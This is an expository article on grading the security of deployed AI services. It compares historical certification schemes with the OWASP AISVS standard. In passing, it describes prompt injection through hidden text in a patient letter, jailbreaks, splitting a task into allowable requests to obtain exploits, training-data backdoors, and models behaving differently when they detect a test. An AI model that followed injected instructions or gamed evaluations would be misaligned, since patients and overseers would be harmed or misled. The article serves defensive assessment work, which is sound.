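# Security classes for deployed AI systems: grading robustness, output integrity, confidentiality and auditability

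## What does a security class say about an AI service?

A security class is a single published level for a deployed AI service, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a hospital assistant that reads patient letters. It shows buyers, regulators and operators how well the service is protected and how strong the evidence for that protection is. Conventional software has had such levels since the 1980s, first under the US Department of Defense's Orange Book and later under the international Common Criteria. A class for an AI service must combine grades on several properties, the most important being adversarial robustness, output integrity, confidentiality and auditability.

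### Why buyers want one level

Developers already publish plenty of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It gives four figures for how often an attacker can hijack Fable 5.1 during coding work by hiding instructions in the material the model reads: 9.26%, 2.05%, 56.87% and 12.80% of attempts. All four are correct, and they differ because Anthropic reports results for two attackers of different strength, each with and without an extra layer of protection. A hospital's procurement officer has no obvious way to use these figures to decide what to buy.

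Many organisations lack the staff to assess an AI service's security themselves. *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University produced for the UK government, reports interviews with five clients in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know where their own operations used AI or what risks came with it. The others knew of the risks but had nobody in-house who could assess them. Five interviews from early 2024 are thin evidence about buyers today, though a lack of in-house expertise is a familiar problem in security purchasing.

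The economic case for security classes is stronger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that shared independent assessments spare each buyer the cost of evaluating a system alone. They also point to adverse selection, in which buyers have no reason to pay more for a careful developer's safety work if they cannot distinguish that developer from a careless one that spends less and makes similar claims. A published class would let buyers see the difference. It would also be short enough for a regulator to write into a rule, such as a minimum class for any service that handles medical records.

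A single level leaves out detail. Two services in the same class can fail in quite different ways, so the test reports have to stay available alongside the class for those able to read them.

### What the class covers

The model is only one part of the AI assistant a hospital buys. The provider adds safeguards (filters, refusals, permissions and monitoring) and the assistant has tools, such as a search function for patient records or the ability to send a message. It also relies on the data stores that hold the letters and the servers it runs on. A weakness in any of these can harm a patient, however good the model is.

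A security class has to apply to the whole service, because two services can run the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and says they have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations. A class for the model alone would have to give both services the same level, even though Fable 5.1 blocks requests that Mythos 5.1 is meant to answer.

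The safeguards can change which model replies. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request as risky cyber work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The June 2026 versions already worked this way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain cyber, biology, chemistry and model-distillation requests among those handed over. Requests were handed over in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's launch post for the June pair, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

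Attackers reach the substitute model, Opus 4.8, far more often. In the coding test against the weaker of the two attackers, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Against the stronger attacker, Anthropic again traced every successful attack to Opus 4.8. A tester who examined only Fable 5.1 would therefore have missed the part of the service where the attacks succeeded. The results don't establish whether Fable 5.1 would have withstood the diverted attacks, because the classifier chooses which requests to divert and may well choose the most dangerous ones.

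Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an assessor treats a result for one component as if it held for the whole. They propose auditing the entire company. A class for a single service covers less, which makes it cheaper to award and easier for a buyer to use, but some risks to the service arise outside it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a thief who copies them from either service's servers has the model behind both. A grade for keeping Fable's weights secret therefore depends partly on how Anthropic guards Mythos.

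A grade applies to an exact product, version and configuration, which certifiers call the target of evaluation. For an AI service, the target needs to include the fallback model, the operator's instructions to the model and the active safeguards, because small changes in configuration can affect the results. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the bare API and 99.53% of the time with the claude.ai website's standing instructions.

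### The four properties

Adversarial robustness means that the service keeps to its rules when someone crafts inputs to make it break them. Two common attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its safeguards forbid. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions planted in content it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a referral letter might contain white text on a white background that tells the assistant to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of the summary. The doctor can't see this text, and if the assistant follows it, the service has failed on robustness.

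Output integrity means that a user receives the unaltered output of the declared model and configuration, and that the output can be traced to both. It fails if the hosting company quietly replaces the model with a cheaper one, or if someone edits the summary on its way to the ward. A fallback such as Fable's is compatible with output integrity if the provider declares it and each answer can be traced to the model that wrote it.

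Confidentiality means that model weights, training data, user data and hidden instructions reach only those authorised to have them. The hospital assistant breaches it when a summary for one patient includes a diagnosis from another patient's letter.

Auditability means that an outsider can establish what the service did and check the provider's claims about it. Suppose a patient is harmed and an investigator asks which version of the assistant summarised the letter and what text it was given. If the vendor kept no logs, or kept logs that its own staff can rewrite, the investigator cannot establish either fact.

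One incident can breach more than one property. For example, a hidden instruction that makes the assistant email records to a stranger breaches both robustness and confidentiality. There is also a case for including other properties, such as availability.

Output integrity means that the declared model produced the answer and nobody altered it. It does not mean that the answer is true, as the everyday sense of "integrity" might suggest. If the letter prescribes 5 mg and the declared model writes 50 mg, the summary is dangerously wrong but its output integrity is intact. A summary from an unauthorised substitute model lacks output integrity even if it gives the right dose. Clinical accuracy testing assesses whether answers are correct, and a high security class is no evidence that they are.

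Injection and tampering also need to be distinguished, since both can leave the doctor with a summary that omits the allergy. In an injection, the declared model writes the false summary itself after reading a poisoned letter, whereas in tampering someone changes a correct summary after the model has written it. A digital signature on the output exposes tampering but not injection, because the signature is still valid on a false summary the model wrote itself.

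Older writing on AI security often combines robustness and integrity. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) start from the classic IT security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They count attacks that make an AI system produce specific wrong outputs as integrity attacks, and acknowledge that this stretches the usual meaning of the word. The broad definition does little harm in a survey of threats, but in a grading scheme it would let a provider earn a high integrity grade with signatures even if any letter given to the model could still steer it.

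A backdoor is hard to classify as a failure of either robustness or output integrity. Berghoff and colleagues describe an attacker who adds manipulated pictures to the training data so that the model reads a stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it as a speed limit. If the provider declared this model, output integrity in the narrow sense holds. The failure then counts against robustness, because a crafted input is needed to trigger it.

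### Three things that "level" can mean

Security schemes use the word "level" for at least three different quantities: how bad a failure would be, how strong an attacker the service resists, and how good the evidence is.

European law bases its levels on severity. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) sets up a framework for certifying digital products and services. Under Article 52, reproduced in Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*, a scheme may use the levels "basic", "substantial" and "high", and the level must match the risk of the intended use, in terms of the probability and impact of an incident. By that logic, a hospital's assistant needs a higher level when it reads patient letters than when the same software reads canteen menus. The hospital can use severity to decide how much protection to demand, but not to determine how much the assistant has.

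A claim that a service "resists prompt injection" means little unless it specifies the attacker, because the result depends on the attacker's strength as well as on the service. In tests of Fable 5.1 with the extra protective layer switched on, two attackers each made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. The weaker one succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios, while the stronger one succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios.

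Evidence provides assurance, which is justified confidence that a protection works as claimed. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify continuously and look for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A strong protection can also have low assurance if nobody has tested it.

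A single number that combines these quantities is hard to interpret. Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks on four axes: how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The first two describe the damage, and the last two describe what the attacker needs. Combining them makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a buyer who saw only the final rating could not tell a highly damaging technique that few people can use from a mildly damaging one that anyone can use.

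### An illustrative scale of evidence

The scale below is an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. It grades evidence only. The right-hand column applies it to the claim that no incoming letter can make the hospital assistant send patient records to an outsider.

| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider describes its protections | The vendor's security document describes a filter that scans letters |
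| 2 | The provider tests against known attacks | The vendor runs 500 published injection texts through the assistant and reports the results |
| 3 | Independent, adaptive attackers test within a stated budget | An outside team learns how the filter works and spends 80 hours rewriting letters to get past it |
| 4 | Structure, proof or hardware gives a guarantee within a stated scope, and an independent party checks it | The part that reads letters has no connection to any part that can send messages, and an outside reviewer confirms this |

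To move from grade 2 to grade 3, a service must be tested independently against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar patterns and remain open to new ones. Anthropic's in-house automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, detects when a safeguard blocks it and can go back to try another route. This test is adaptive, but the provider conducts it, so the service would stay at grade 2. An outside laboratory that only replays a fixed list of attacks would not raise the service to grade 3 either.

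Grade 4 gives the strongest guarantee, and usually the narrowest. In the hospital example, it covers how records are sent. A poisoned letter could still distort the summary without violating the guarantee.

A grade is valid only if the evidence supports the vendor's claim. If the outside team extracts the records in its first afternoon, the vendor does not get grade 3, because the evidence is excellent but shows that the claim is false. The attacker's strength is recorded with the grade, as in "grade 3, one team, 80 hours", so that a buyer can judge whether the hospital's likely attackers would put in more effort.

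A robustness grade has to name the rule the safeguards were supposed to enforce as well as the budget, or a provider could improve its grade by forbidding less. For example, Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for publicly known software vulnerabilities. The testers obtained none from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that were each allowable. Four of those ten sessions ended in an exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether this counts as a success for the safeguards depends on the rule, which Anthropic wrote itself.

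## How do conventional schemes turn security properties into levels?

Governments and standards bodies have been turning security properties into levels since 1983. Their schemes differ mainly in whether they grade a product's functionality (its security features, such as passwords, access rules and logs) on the same scale as assurance, and in whether they merge confidentiality, integrity and accountability into one level or grade each property and publish all the grades.

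### The Orange Book: one cumulative ladder

The US Department of Defense (1985) revised the 1983 text of the Orange Book, nicknamed for the colour of its cover, and made it mandatory for its own evaluations of systems that handle classified data. The criteria were meant to guide manufacturers, give buyers a standard for judging systems and supply wording for contracts.

Evaluators placed each product in one of seven classes. Class D was for products that they examined and found unfit for a higher class. The other six classes built on one another. The table condenses the Department's requirements and the class summaries that the US National Research Council reprinted in *The Orange Book* (1991).

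| Class | Features added | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| C1, Discretionary Security Protection | Users log in and decide who may open their files | Tests show that the controls work as documented and have no obvious bypass |
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Access rules for single users, an audit trail, and storage that holds no old data when the system reuses it | Tests also look for obvious routes to the audit log and to other users' resources |
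| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Sensitivity labels on users and data, with access rules that follow the labels | A specialist team analyses the design and source code, and the developer removes the flaws it finds |
| B2, Structured Protection | Access rules for every user, program and resource, and stronger log-in | A formal model of the security policy and an analysis of covert channels |
| B3, Security Domains | Enforcement code that checks every access and resists tampering, audit alarms, and recovery procedures | Enforcement code small enough to analyse and test |
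| A1, Verified Design | None | A formal specification of the design, and formal verification of it |

A covert channel is a leak outside the access rules, as when one program signals to another by filling and emptying a shared disk.

Divisions C and B differ in who decides on access. In a C2 system, the owner of a file chooses which colleagues can open it. A B1 system also compares the user's clearance with the file's label. A user cleared to Secret can read Secret and Confidential files but not Top Secret ones. A program running at Secret can write to Secret and Top Secret files but not to Confidential ones. The ban on writing to lower levels stops a malicious program from copying a secret into a file that users with lower clearances can read.

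These label rules protect secrecy but do little for integrity. They let programs write to files with higher labels, so a program with no clearance can pass the label check and overwrite part of a Top Secret file, although the file owner's access settings may still block it.

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* traces the emphasis on secrecy to a problem the US Air Force faced around 1970. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for classified missions. It wanted staff without clearance to keep using its computers even when those computers also held classified data. The classes from B1 upwards represent increasing confidence that a machine can keep users without clearance away from classified data. The National Research Council reported that many commercial buyers found the emphasis on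 preventing disclosure excessive, and it judged the coverage of integrity and auditing too thin.

The scale also ties features to assurance. Moving from C2 to B1 requires adding labels, while moving from B3 to A1 requires only stronger evidence that the design is correct. A vendor that formally verified a product with only C2 features would still have received C2.

A product could miss a class because it lacked a single feature. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but it was rated C1 in 1984. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on object reuse, because RACF did not guarantee that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the machine too much.

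*Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (National Research Council, 1991) nevertheless gives good reasons for bundling. Evaluators get faster when they see many products aimed at the same class. Having only a few classes concentrates demand, so vendors can spread development costs over more customers. Bundling also protects inexperienced buyers from incoherent combinations, such as elaborate access controls with no audit log.

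Conversely, a vendor got no credit for work outside the prescribed bundle. A system with extra integrity controls for commercial record-keeping got the same class as one without them. LOCK, a government-funded project, aimed beyond A1, but no higher class existed. The bundle was also hard to update. As of 1991, the US evaluation centre had not rated any computer with network software included in the evaluated product, although buyers would connect many of the rated computers to networks. The Council concluded that a somewhat less bundled scheme would serve users and vendors better.

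### ITSEC: features on one scale, assurance on another

The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), a joint scheme of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, gave a product separate ratings for functionality and assurance.

In the 1990 draft, which the National Research Council describes, functionality classes F1 to F5 correspond roughly to the features of Orange Book classes C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3. Five more classes cover matters that the Orange Book had neglected: data and program integrity (F6), availability (F7), integrity of data in transit (F8), confidentiality of data in transit (F9) and network security (F10). The final 1991 edition renamed these classes and kept the split.

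Assurance levels run from E0, for products that fail evaluation, to E6. E1 requires testing. E2 adds control over versions and distribution, and E3 requires the developer to give evaluators the detailed design and source code. E4 adds a rigorous search for vulnerabilities. At E5 the developer must show that the source code matches the detailed design, and at E6 it must supply formal models and descriptions and show that they correspond.

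Each Orange Book class combines a level of security features (F) with a level of assurance (E). C2 translates roughly to F2 with E2. B3 becomes F5 with E5 and A1 becomes F5 with E6, which shows that they differ only in assurance. The reverse translation loses information, because a product with F2 features and E6 assurance has no matching Orange Book class and would drop to C2.

The extra detail makes ratings harder to compare. In principle a product could combine any one of F1 to F5 with any selection from F6 to F10 and any assurance level from E1 to E6. That gives 5 × 32 × 6 = 960 possible ratings, compared with six passing classes in the Orange Book. The Council liked the separation but worried that so many combinations might cause confusion.

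Assurance ratings rest partly on indirect evidence. The Council imagines two identical products. Developers with top-secret clearances build one in a guarded facility and document every step. Developers without clearances build the other in an ordinary office and document little. An evaluator would probably give the second a much lower assurance rating, even though it is no less secure.

### Canada's criteria: a grade for each service

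*The Canadian Trusted Computer Product Evaluation Criteria* (CTCPEC; Bačić, Cohen and colleagues, 1993) is the closest precedent for grading an AI service on four properties. It divided functionality into confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, and added a scale for assurance.

However, the criteria grade a product on individual "services" rather than on confidentiality or integrity as a whole. The four headings contain 17 services, each with its own levels. The audit service, for example, runs from WA-0 (Non-compliant) through WA-1 (External Audit), WA-2 (Security Audit), WA-3 (Security Audit & Alarm) and WA-4 (Detailed Audit) to WA-5 (Advanced Detection). A complete rating is a list of levels, such as the criteria's example CD-2, CR-1, AC-1, WI-1, WA-2, T-2, which breaks down as follows.

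| Code | Heading | Service | Name of the level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-2 | Confidentiality | Discretionary Confidentiality | Basic Discretionary Confidentiality | CD-4 |
| CR-1 | Confidentiality | Object Reuse | Object Reuse | CR-1 |
| AC-1 | Availability | Containment | Quotas | AC-3 |
| WI-1 | Accountability | Identification and Authentication | External I&A | WI-3 |
| WA-2 | Accountability | Audit | Security Audit | WA-5 |
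| T-2 | Assurance | Applies to the whole product | Assurance Level T-2 | T-7 |

This product has no integrity rating because a vendor can leave out services it does not offer. A code of zero would instead mean that the vendor claimed the service but the product failed.

Bačić and colleagues state that having the same number on two services does not mean the two results are equal. For example, CR-1 is the best possible result for object reuse, while WA-1 is the lowest pass for audit. An average over the list would therefore be meaningless.

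Each service is graded separately, but a level in one can require a minimum level in another. An appendix on constraints, published with *Rationale for the Criteria, Services and Levels of Service* (1993), explains why. To reach CC-1, the lowest pass for covert channels, a product needs CR-1 and assurance of at least T-3. It needs CR-1 because searching for subtle leaks is pointless if users can read what others left behind in shared storage. CC-2 also requires the product to record the use of some covert channels, so it needs WA-1 for the audit log. WA-1 in turn needs WI-1, because a log has to identify users.

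The criteria's designers wanted each level to bring an identifiable gain in protection and to differ so clearly from its neighbours that repeated evaluations would reach the same result. They set no limit on the rate at which a covert channel may carry data, because the danger of a given rate depends on where the product runs. To keep results repeatable, CC-3 instead requires removing every channel that the analysis identifies, a rule the *Rationale* calls extreme but easy to verify.

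The Canadian headings of confidentiality and accountability map closely to the AI properties of confidentiality and auditability. Integrity overlaps with output integrity, since both concern unauthorised changes, and one of the Canadian examples is the correctness of patients' drug doses in a hospital. Availability is not among the four AI properties. Adversarial robustness has no Canadian counterpart. The Canadian service called Robustness belongs to availability and concerns whether a product keeps running when a component fails.

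The Canadian scheme and the illustrative four-grade scale also differ in how they grade assurance. A Canadian product gets a single T level for all its services, while the illustrative scale grades the evidence for each property separately. Suppose hardware guarantees and an outside review support a hospital assistant's confidentiality, but only the vendor's own tests support its robustness. The illustrative scale can show grade 4 for confidentiality and grade 2 for robustness, a difference that a single assurance level would hide.

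A scheme that grades properties separately can still offer standard packages. The Canadian criteria include ready-made profiles equivalent to C2, B1, B2 and B3, so a buyer could ask for a familiar bundle and still see its separate grades.

### The Common Criteria: choose the features, grade the assurance

The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC at the end of the 1990s and also drew on the Canadian work. An accredited laboratory now evaluates a product, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and more than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate (Patel, 2026, *SoK*).

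The standard contains two catalogues of requirements. Functional requirements describe what a product must do, such as record security events or check who a user is. Assurance requirements describe the documents a developer must supply and the checks evaluators must make. The functional catalogue has no overall scale. Someone has to choose requirements from it, and two kinds of document record the choice.

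A protection profile lists the requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls. A government agency can use one to state its needs once for all vendors. A security target is a vendor's document for one product. It sets out the claims that evaluators will check and identifies the target of evaluation, meaning the parts of the product that the evaluation covers. A firewall vendor, for example, can write a security target that follows the firewall profile.

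The product boundary can change how much assurance a certificate gives. As Patel explains, a vendor can declare that a company directory outside the product handles log-in. Evaluators then assume that log-in is secure and do not test it. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate.

Seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, grade the evidence:

- EAL1: functionally tested
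- EAL2: structurally tested
- EAL3: methodically tested and checked
- EAL4: methodically designed, tested and reviewed
- EAL5: semiformally designed and tested
- EAL6: semiformally verified design and tested
- EAL7: formally verified design and tested

At EAL1, evaluators work largely from the product, its guidance and a basic specification. By EAL4 they also see the design and part of the source code, and EAL7 requires formal methods. An EAL does not indicate which features a product has, so a smart card and a firewall can both be rated EAL4 while sharing almost no functions. CSA's *Information technology security techniques evaluation criteria for IT security* (2009), the Canadian edition of the assurance volume, has a separate scale for products that vendors assemble from several components. The US authority has since dropped EALs and requires each product to match a protection profile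 exactly.

### Scoring how hard an attack is

Each EAL also sets a minimum strength of attacker that the product must withstand. Evaluators search for vulnerabilities and score the effort each attack would take, which the Common Criteria calls attack potential. They use a points table in the Common Evaluation Methodology, the evaluators' handbook. The example below uses the points from version 3.1 (2017) and an invented attack, in which someone exploits a flaw in a hospital's remote-access gateway to read patient records.

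| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks ("up to one month") | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Design details that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement ("restricted") | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the gateway for several weeks ("moderate") | 4 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer ("standard") | 0 |
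| Total | | 17 |

The handbook sorts totals into bands: Basic for 0 to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic for 10 to 13, Moderate for 14 to 19, High for 20 to 24 and Beyond High from 25. At 17 points, this attack requires an attacker of Moderate potential. The gateway can therefore pass at EAL4, which requires resistance to attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, but it fails at EAL5, which requires resistance to Moderate attackers.

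If someone then publishes a working script, a proficient user (3 points) can run the attack in an afternoon (0) with public information (0), brief access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). The total falls to 4, so the gateway no longer meets even EAL1, although the product has not changed.

Adding points also makes different obstacles interchangeable. An attack that takes two months (7 points), a proficient attacker (3) and custom-built equipment (7) scores 17 as well, if it requires no inside knowledge and access is unlimited. A hospital might worry far more about the expert with an ordinary computer than about someone who has to build special hardware, yet both attacks fall in the same band.

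### Taking the highest rating, or keeping them all

FIPS 199, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2004, rates the severity of the harm that a security failure could cause. Federal agencies use it to label each type of information low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one.

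Take a federal hospital whose assistant handles patient letters and staff rotas:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient letters | Moderate | High | Low |
| Staff rotas | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The bottom row lists the highest rating in each column. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200 (2006), the highest rating in that row sets the level for the whole system, which makes this a high-impact system. The hospital therefore starts from the most demanding set of security controls, even for confidentiality, which was rated only moderate. Taking the maximum is cautious, because one severe consequence is enough to justify strong protection. It also discards information, because the overall rating of "high" doesn't show that integrity was the reason.

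Part 3-3 (2013) of IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, groups its requirements under seven headings and rates each heading separately on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources and high motivation.

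An operator sets a target for each zone of its plant and compares it with what a product can deliver. The following figures for a waterworks control system are invented.

| Requirement group | Operator's target | Product's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 2 | 3 |
| Use control | 2 | 2 |
| System integrity | 3 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 2 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 |
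| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 3 |

The row-by-row comparison shows that the product falls short on system integrity, and extra strength in log-in or confidentiality cannot make up for that. Comparing totals or averages would hide the shortfall, because the product's levels add up to 16 and the targets to 15. The operator can look for another product or add protection around this one, and then check the level that the installed system achieves.

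### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Properties graded | Are features and assurance separate? | How the overall level is formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (1983, revised 1985) | Mainly confidentiality, with some accountability | No | The highest class whose cumulative requirements the product meets in full |
| ITSEC (1990 draft) | Access control, integrity, availability and network security | Yes: F1 to F10 and E0 to E6 | No single level; the rating pairs functionality classes with an assurance level |
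| CTCPEC (1993) | Confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, through 17 services | Yes: service levels and T-0 to T-7 | No single level; the rating lists every service level and one assurance level |
| Common Criteria (late 1990s onwards) | Whatever the protection profile or security target specifies | Yes: functional requirements and EAL1 to EAL7 | The EAL summarises assurance only; some authorities certify against a profile without an EAL |
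| FIPS 199 with FIPS 200 (2004, 2006) | Potential harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability | Not applicable: the ratings describe harm | The highest of the three impact ratings |
| IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) | Seven groups of security requirements | Yes: another part of the standard covers development practice | No single level; the seven levels stay in a vector |

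## Which graded schemes for AI systems exist already?

The closest existing scheme to a security class for AI services is AISVS, a standard from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its web security guides. AISVS sorts security requirements into three levels. A paper from another OWASP project proposes AI-DAL, a scale of how much harm a failure could do. Neither scheme offers a certificate based on independent tests. Other standards, laws and audit programmes partly overlap with these schemes, but often have no levels.

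### AISVS: requirements at three levels

OWASP released version 1.0 of the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) in 2026, modelling it on an older standard for web applications. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each written so that a reviewer can check it. One is to verify that the login credentials of AI agents change on a defined schedule.

Every requirement belongs to one of three levels, which OWASP describes as follows.

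| Level | Requirements | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline controls | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries |

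Organisations choose their own target level according to risk, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2. The vendor of a hospital assistant, for example, could defend level 2 because the assistant processes personal data, or level 3 because it works in a regulated industry.

The chapters mostly follow the parts of an AI system, such as training data, memory and access control, rather than the four properties. Adversarial robustness has its own chapter, but other chapters also contain requirements that affect it. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* gives an example from the chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Operators must screen tool output for hidden instructions before the model reads it. The chapter on agents also requires human approval for high-impact actions and a switch for shutting an agent down, both of which limit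 the damage when an injection succeeds.

Like an Orange Book class, a single AISVS level therefore doesn't show which properties kept a system from reaching the next level. A hospital that knows only that a service meets level 2 can't tell whether it missed level 3 on robustness, confidentiality or both.

### What rises between level 1 and level 3

The table shows what the higher levels add, using paraphrased requirements from the March 2026 drafts of two chapters, *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* and *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*. OWASP revised the text before releasing version 1.0, so the final wording and levels may differ.

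| Property | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Evaluate models in high-risk roles against known attack techniques (11.2.1) | Evaluate with attacks designed to defeat the deployed defences, and confirm that robustness has not measurably fallen between releases (11.2.4) |
| Output integrity (in part) | Track the versions of security policies, such as filter settings (11.7.1) | Limit how far and how fast an AI system can change its own configuration (11.9.4) |
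| Confidentiality | Slow down repeated queries, so that reconstructing training data costs more (11.4.2) | Simulate attacks that try to tell whether a record was in the training data, and show that they do little better than guessing (11.3.3) |
| Auditability | Send logs in standard formats to the organisation's central security monitoring (13.2.2) | Detect jailbreaks spread over several messages, none of them openly malicious (13.2.8) |

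For robustness, the move from known attacks to adaptive ones resembles the move from grade 2 to grade 3 on the illustrative scale of evidence, but neither requirement sets a fixed limit on the attack success rate. A vendor can complete the level 1 evaluation by running a library of published attacks, even if half of them succeed. Level 3 compares the new release with the previous one, so a service passes if adaptive attackers succeed in 40% of attempts against both. The draft also sets no minimum for the attackers' time or skill, which the Common Criteria would score.

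Level 3 also requires testers to assess whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test (11.1.5), a problem that conventional products rarely pose. If the model does, a good test result may not carry over to patients' letters.

The confidentiality requirement at level 3 is stronger because it specifies a result. Suppose a vendor trained its assistant on letters from one hospital. An attacker who holds a patient's letter might query the assistant to find out whether that letter was in the training data, and so learn that the patient was treated there. The vendor must show that such attacks do barely better than random guessing. Level 2, which falls between the two requirements in the table, concerns the training method. For sensitive data, it requires differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model.

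To protect against copying of the model, each AISVS level adds a feature: level 1 requires limits on the number of queries, level 2 an automated detector for suspicious query patterns, and level 3 a watermark or fingerprint that identifies unauthorised copies. The watermark or fingerprint helps the owner recognise a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft. A higher AISVS level can therefore mean either better evidence, as with adaptive attacks, or another feature, as with watermarks. ITSEC and the Common Criteria treat evidence and features separately.

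Output integrity fits the standard least well. The requirements in the table help to keep the declared configuration in place, but they don't show which model produced a particular answer. A January draft of the chapter on outputs, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, requires applications at level 1 to check the format of every output, cap its length and treat it as untrusted input to other software. An application could meet these requirements even if someone had secretly replaced its model with a cheaper one. Version 1.0 also has chapters on managing changes to models and on their supply chain. These are relevant to whether the right model enters service, but proving that this model produced a given summary is a further step.

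The logging requirements mainly help the provider's staff notice attacks. At level 2, log entries for security events must include details such as the model's identifier and the safety filter's decisions, which would also help an investigator after a patient came to harm. An outsider would still need access to the logs and some reason to believe that nobody had edited them.

OWASP's overview of version 1.0 doesn't divide the 191 requirements by level, but the March draft of the robustness chapter gives an idea of the spread. Of its 41 requirements, 7 are at level 1, 20 at level 2 and 14 at level 3. If a service must also meet the requirements of all lower levels, as the advice to aim for "at least Level 2" implies, moving from level 1 to level 2 raises the number of requirements in that chapter from 7 to 27.

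Requirement numbers can change between versions. In June 2026, OWASP moved the logging rules from several chapters into chapter 12 (*Consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, 2026). Requirement C9.4.3 had covered audit records for agents, but in version 1.0 that number refers to the rule about changing agents' credentials. A hospital that writes C9.4.3 into a contract therefore needs to name the version, and OWASP recommends the form "v1.0-C9.4.3" for this reason.

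### Who verifies an AISVS level?

OWASP offers AISVS to developers, security engineers, buyers and auditors. It does not limit verification to outsiders, and its overview mentions no certificate. The March draft's *Preface* lets reviewers check conformance by testing, inspection or audit, so a reviewer could attack a filter or only inspect its settings.

In *Assessment and Certification*, written for an earlier draft standard on language models, OWASP states that it does not certify vendors, verifiers or software. Other firms may sell assessments if they don't claim OWASP's official approval, but OWASP advises buyers to be cautious about any trust mark those firms award. It also recommends "open book" reviews, in which the assessor gets inside access.

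The March draft on robustness labels each requirement D, V or D/V, presumably for developer and verifier. No level 1 requirement is labelled V alone, but 5 of the 14 at level 3 are, including the one on adaptive attacks. A separate verifier therefore seems to do more of the work at higher levels, though that verifier could be a colleague of the developers.

Firms use the standard in different ways. *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), by the consultancy Blueinfy, describes sending AISVS questions to development teams before or during construction. Blueinfy reports fewer redesigns as a result but gives no figures, and it sells this kind of work. The approach still makes sense, because some flaws are hard to remove later. If the hospital assistant keeps every patient's letters in one shared memory, separating them after launch could mean rebuilding the service.

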